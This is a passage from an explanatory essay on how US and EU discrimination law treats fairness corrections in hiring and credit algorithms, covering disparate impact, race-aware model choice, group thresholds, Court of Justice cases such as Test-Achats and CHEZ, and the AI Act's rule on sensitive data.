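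Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, criticises this retreat in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She sees disparate impact as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring, because it forces them to show that a screening tool measures what the job requires. For now, an employer whose tool has unequal error rates faces little risk from federal agencies, but using race to equalise those rates is riskier than before.

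### Is it disparate treatment to train a rule on group data?

Suppose an employer has two hiring models that don't take race as an input. Both are 85% accurate, but the gap in true positive rates between racial groups is ten percentage points for one and three for the other. The employer uses race data to measure these gaps and picks the model with the smaller one. That model applies the same rule to every applicant, but the employer considered race when choosing it.

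In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expected courts to treat fairness corrections in general as "algorithmic affirmative action", which would put them at serious risk of violating equal protection. Even before the Harvard decision, rulings on university admissions had prohibited numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Ho and Xiang saw more hope in cases about government contracts, which had allowed numerical remedies for a public body's own past discrimination. But the size of such a remedy would depend on how much of the present gap the body had caused, and a correction of that size would not necessarily equalise error rates.

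*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent, 2020) considers an employer that includes race as an input to a promotion algorithm to counteract the disparate impact of a race-blind version. Bent concludes that existing law does not clearly settle whether this is legal. Like Ho and Xiang, Bent looks for a defence in affirmative action law.

Kim objects in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a designer needs that defence only if the correction is discriminatory to begin with. Building a model involves many choices about data, features and targets. None of the possible models is neutral, and applicants are not entitled to any particular one. In the example, a White applicant who would have been hired under the first model has therefore lost nothing they had a right to. *Ricci* supports this to some extent, because the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam when the city discarded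 the results, whereas the employer in the example chose its model before anyone applied.

*Stretching Human Laws* similarly argues that disparate learning processes, which are group-blind rules trained with group data, can comply with Title VII because they resemble audits that the law already accepts. The comparison works well for an employer choosing between two models, but less well for a rule that learns to favour long hair or certain postcodes because they are more common in one group. Lipton and colleagues regard this as indirect group treatment.

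Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends some uses of race at the moment of decision too, and argues that the law restricts such uses less than many designers assume. Hellman distinguishes using different thresholds for different racial groups from using different "tracks", in which an algorithm uses race to decide how to interpret other evidence. For example, moving house often might predict reoffending in only one group. An algorithm with two tracks would count frequent moves only for that group, and then apply the same threshold to everybody.

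The distinction between group-specific scores and group-specific thresholds makes sense when the purpose is accuracy, but it is harder to maintain when the purpose is equal error rates, because lowering group B's threshold by ten points produces the same decisions as adding ten points to its scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans both practices for job tests.

Unlike Kim, the Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, the employer in the example has discriminated by picking the second model for its smaller gap. The new credit rule supports a similar conclusion, since it still prohibits lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

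But the opinion supports its claim partly by citing a dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision not to hear a challenge to a selective high school in Virginia. The school had reserved places for the top students at every middle school, partly to increase diversity. The Court's decision left in place a lower court's ruling in favour of the school.

Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* argues that equal protection separately prohibits treating people differently by race and intending to harm a racial group. A school can adopt a neutral rule to increase diversity without doing either. The same reasoning would permit a group-blind rule that a designer chose to reduce errors in one group. This reasoning would be harder to apply if the designer had equalized error rates by deliberately making more errors in the other group, as in the levelling-down examples.

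The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on a group-blind rule trained to equalise error rates. An employer is safest if it chooses in advance between models that use only job-related features and predict about equally well.

### The European Union

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin or sex. *Indirect discrimination* is applying a neutral requirement that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the requirement has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The EU rules on race and sex cover work and many services. Those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work, though many member states have laws that cover more.

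Accuracy is generally no defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though sex helped to predict claims. Finland's discrimination tribunal applied similar reasoning to credit in 2018. A lender had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man because of a score based partly on sex, age, native language and place of residence. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and the tribunal prohibited the practice. A group-aware score can therefore be unlawful in Europe even if it is calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold.

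Separate thresholds would have to count as *positive action*, meaning measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. The Court of Justice allows this within narrow limits, which it set mainly in cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected automatic preference for a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such a preference because the employer still had to consider each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that put a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man.

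The separate thresholds in the income case also put some applicants ahead of others who were far more likely to repay. A court that applied the reasoning of *Abrahamsson* to loans would be very unlikely to allow these thresholds.

A decision rule that ignores group membership can still discriminate directly. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The Court of Justice said this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. A shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma could also bring a claim. A designer who picks postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity would face the same argument.

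Unequal error rates could help to show that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, but the EU directives set no numerical test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that equalised odds fits badly with the aims of European discrimination law. A perfect predictor satisfies it, so a bank can meet it while reproducing any inequality in the recorded outcomes. They wanted anyone using such a measure to justify it. Their argument is strongest where the outcome is a past human decision, such as who got promoted, and weaker where it is a fact such as whether a loan was repaid.

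The EU's data protection law normally forbids processing sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, health and religion, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare benefits. These providers may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass the data to others, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

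These conditions suit a provider that checks a model or trains a group-blind one, but not one that sets separate thresholds by ethnicity, because a bank would have to keep asking every new applicant about their ethnicity. The Act also requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and to act against them, but it doesn't name equal error rates or any other measure. Even where the Act permits processing the data, the corrected rule must still comply with the directives on discrimination.

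In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which would extend the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 that kept the stricter wording. They also agreed to postpone the main duties for hiring, credit and welfare systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The original article covers only the provider of a system. The wider permission would also let a bank that buys its credit score from another company use data on ethnicity to check the score's error rates among its own customers, who may differ from the people in the provider's records.
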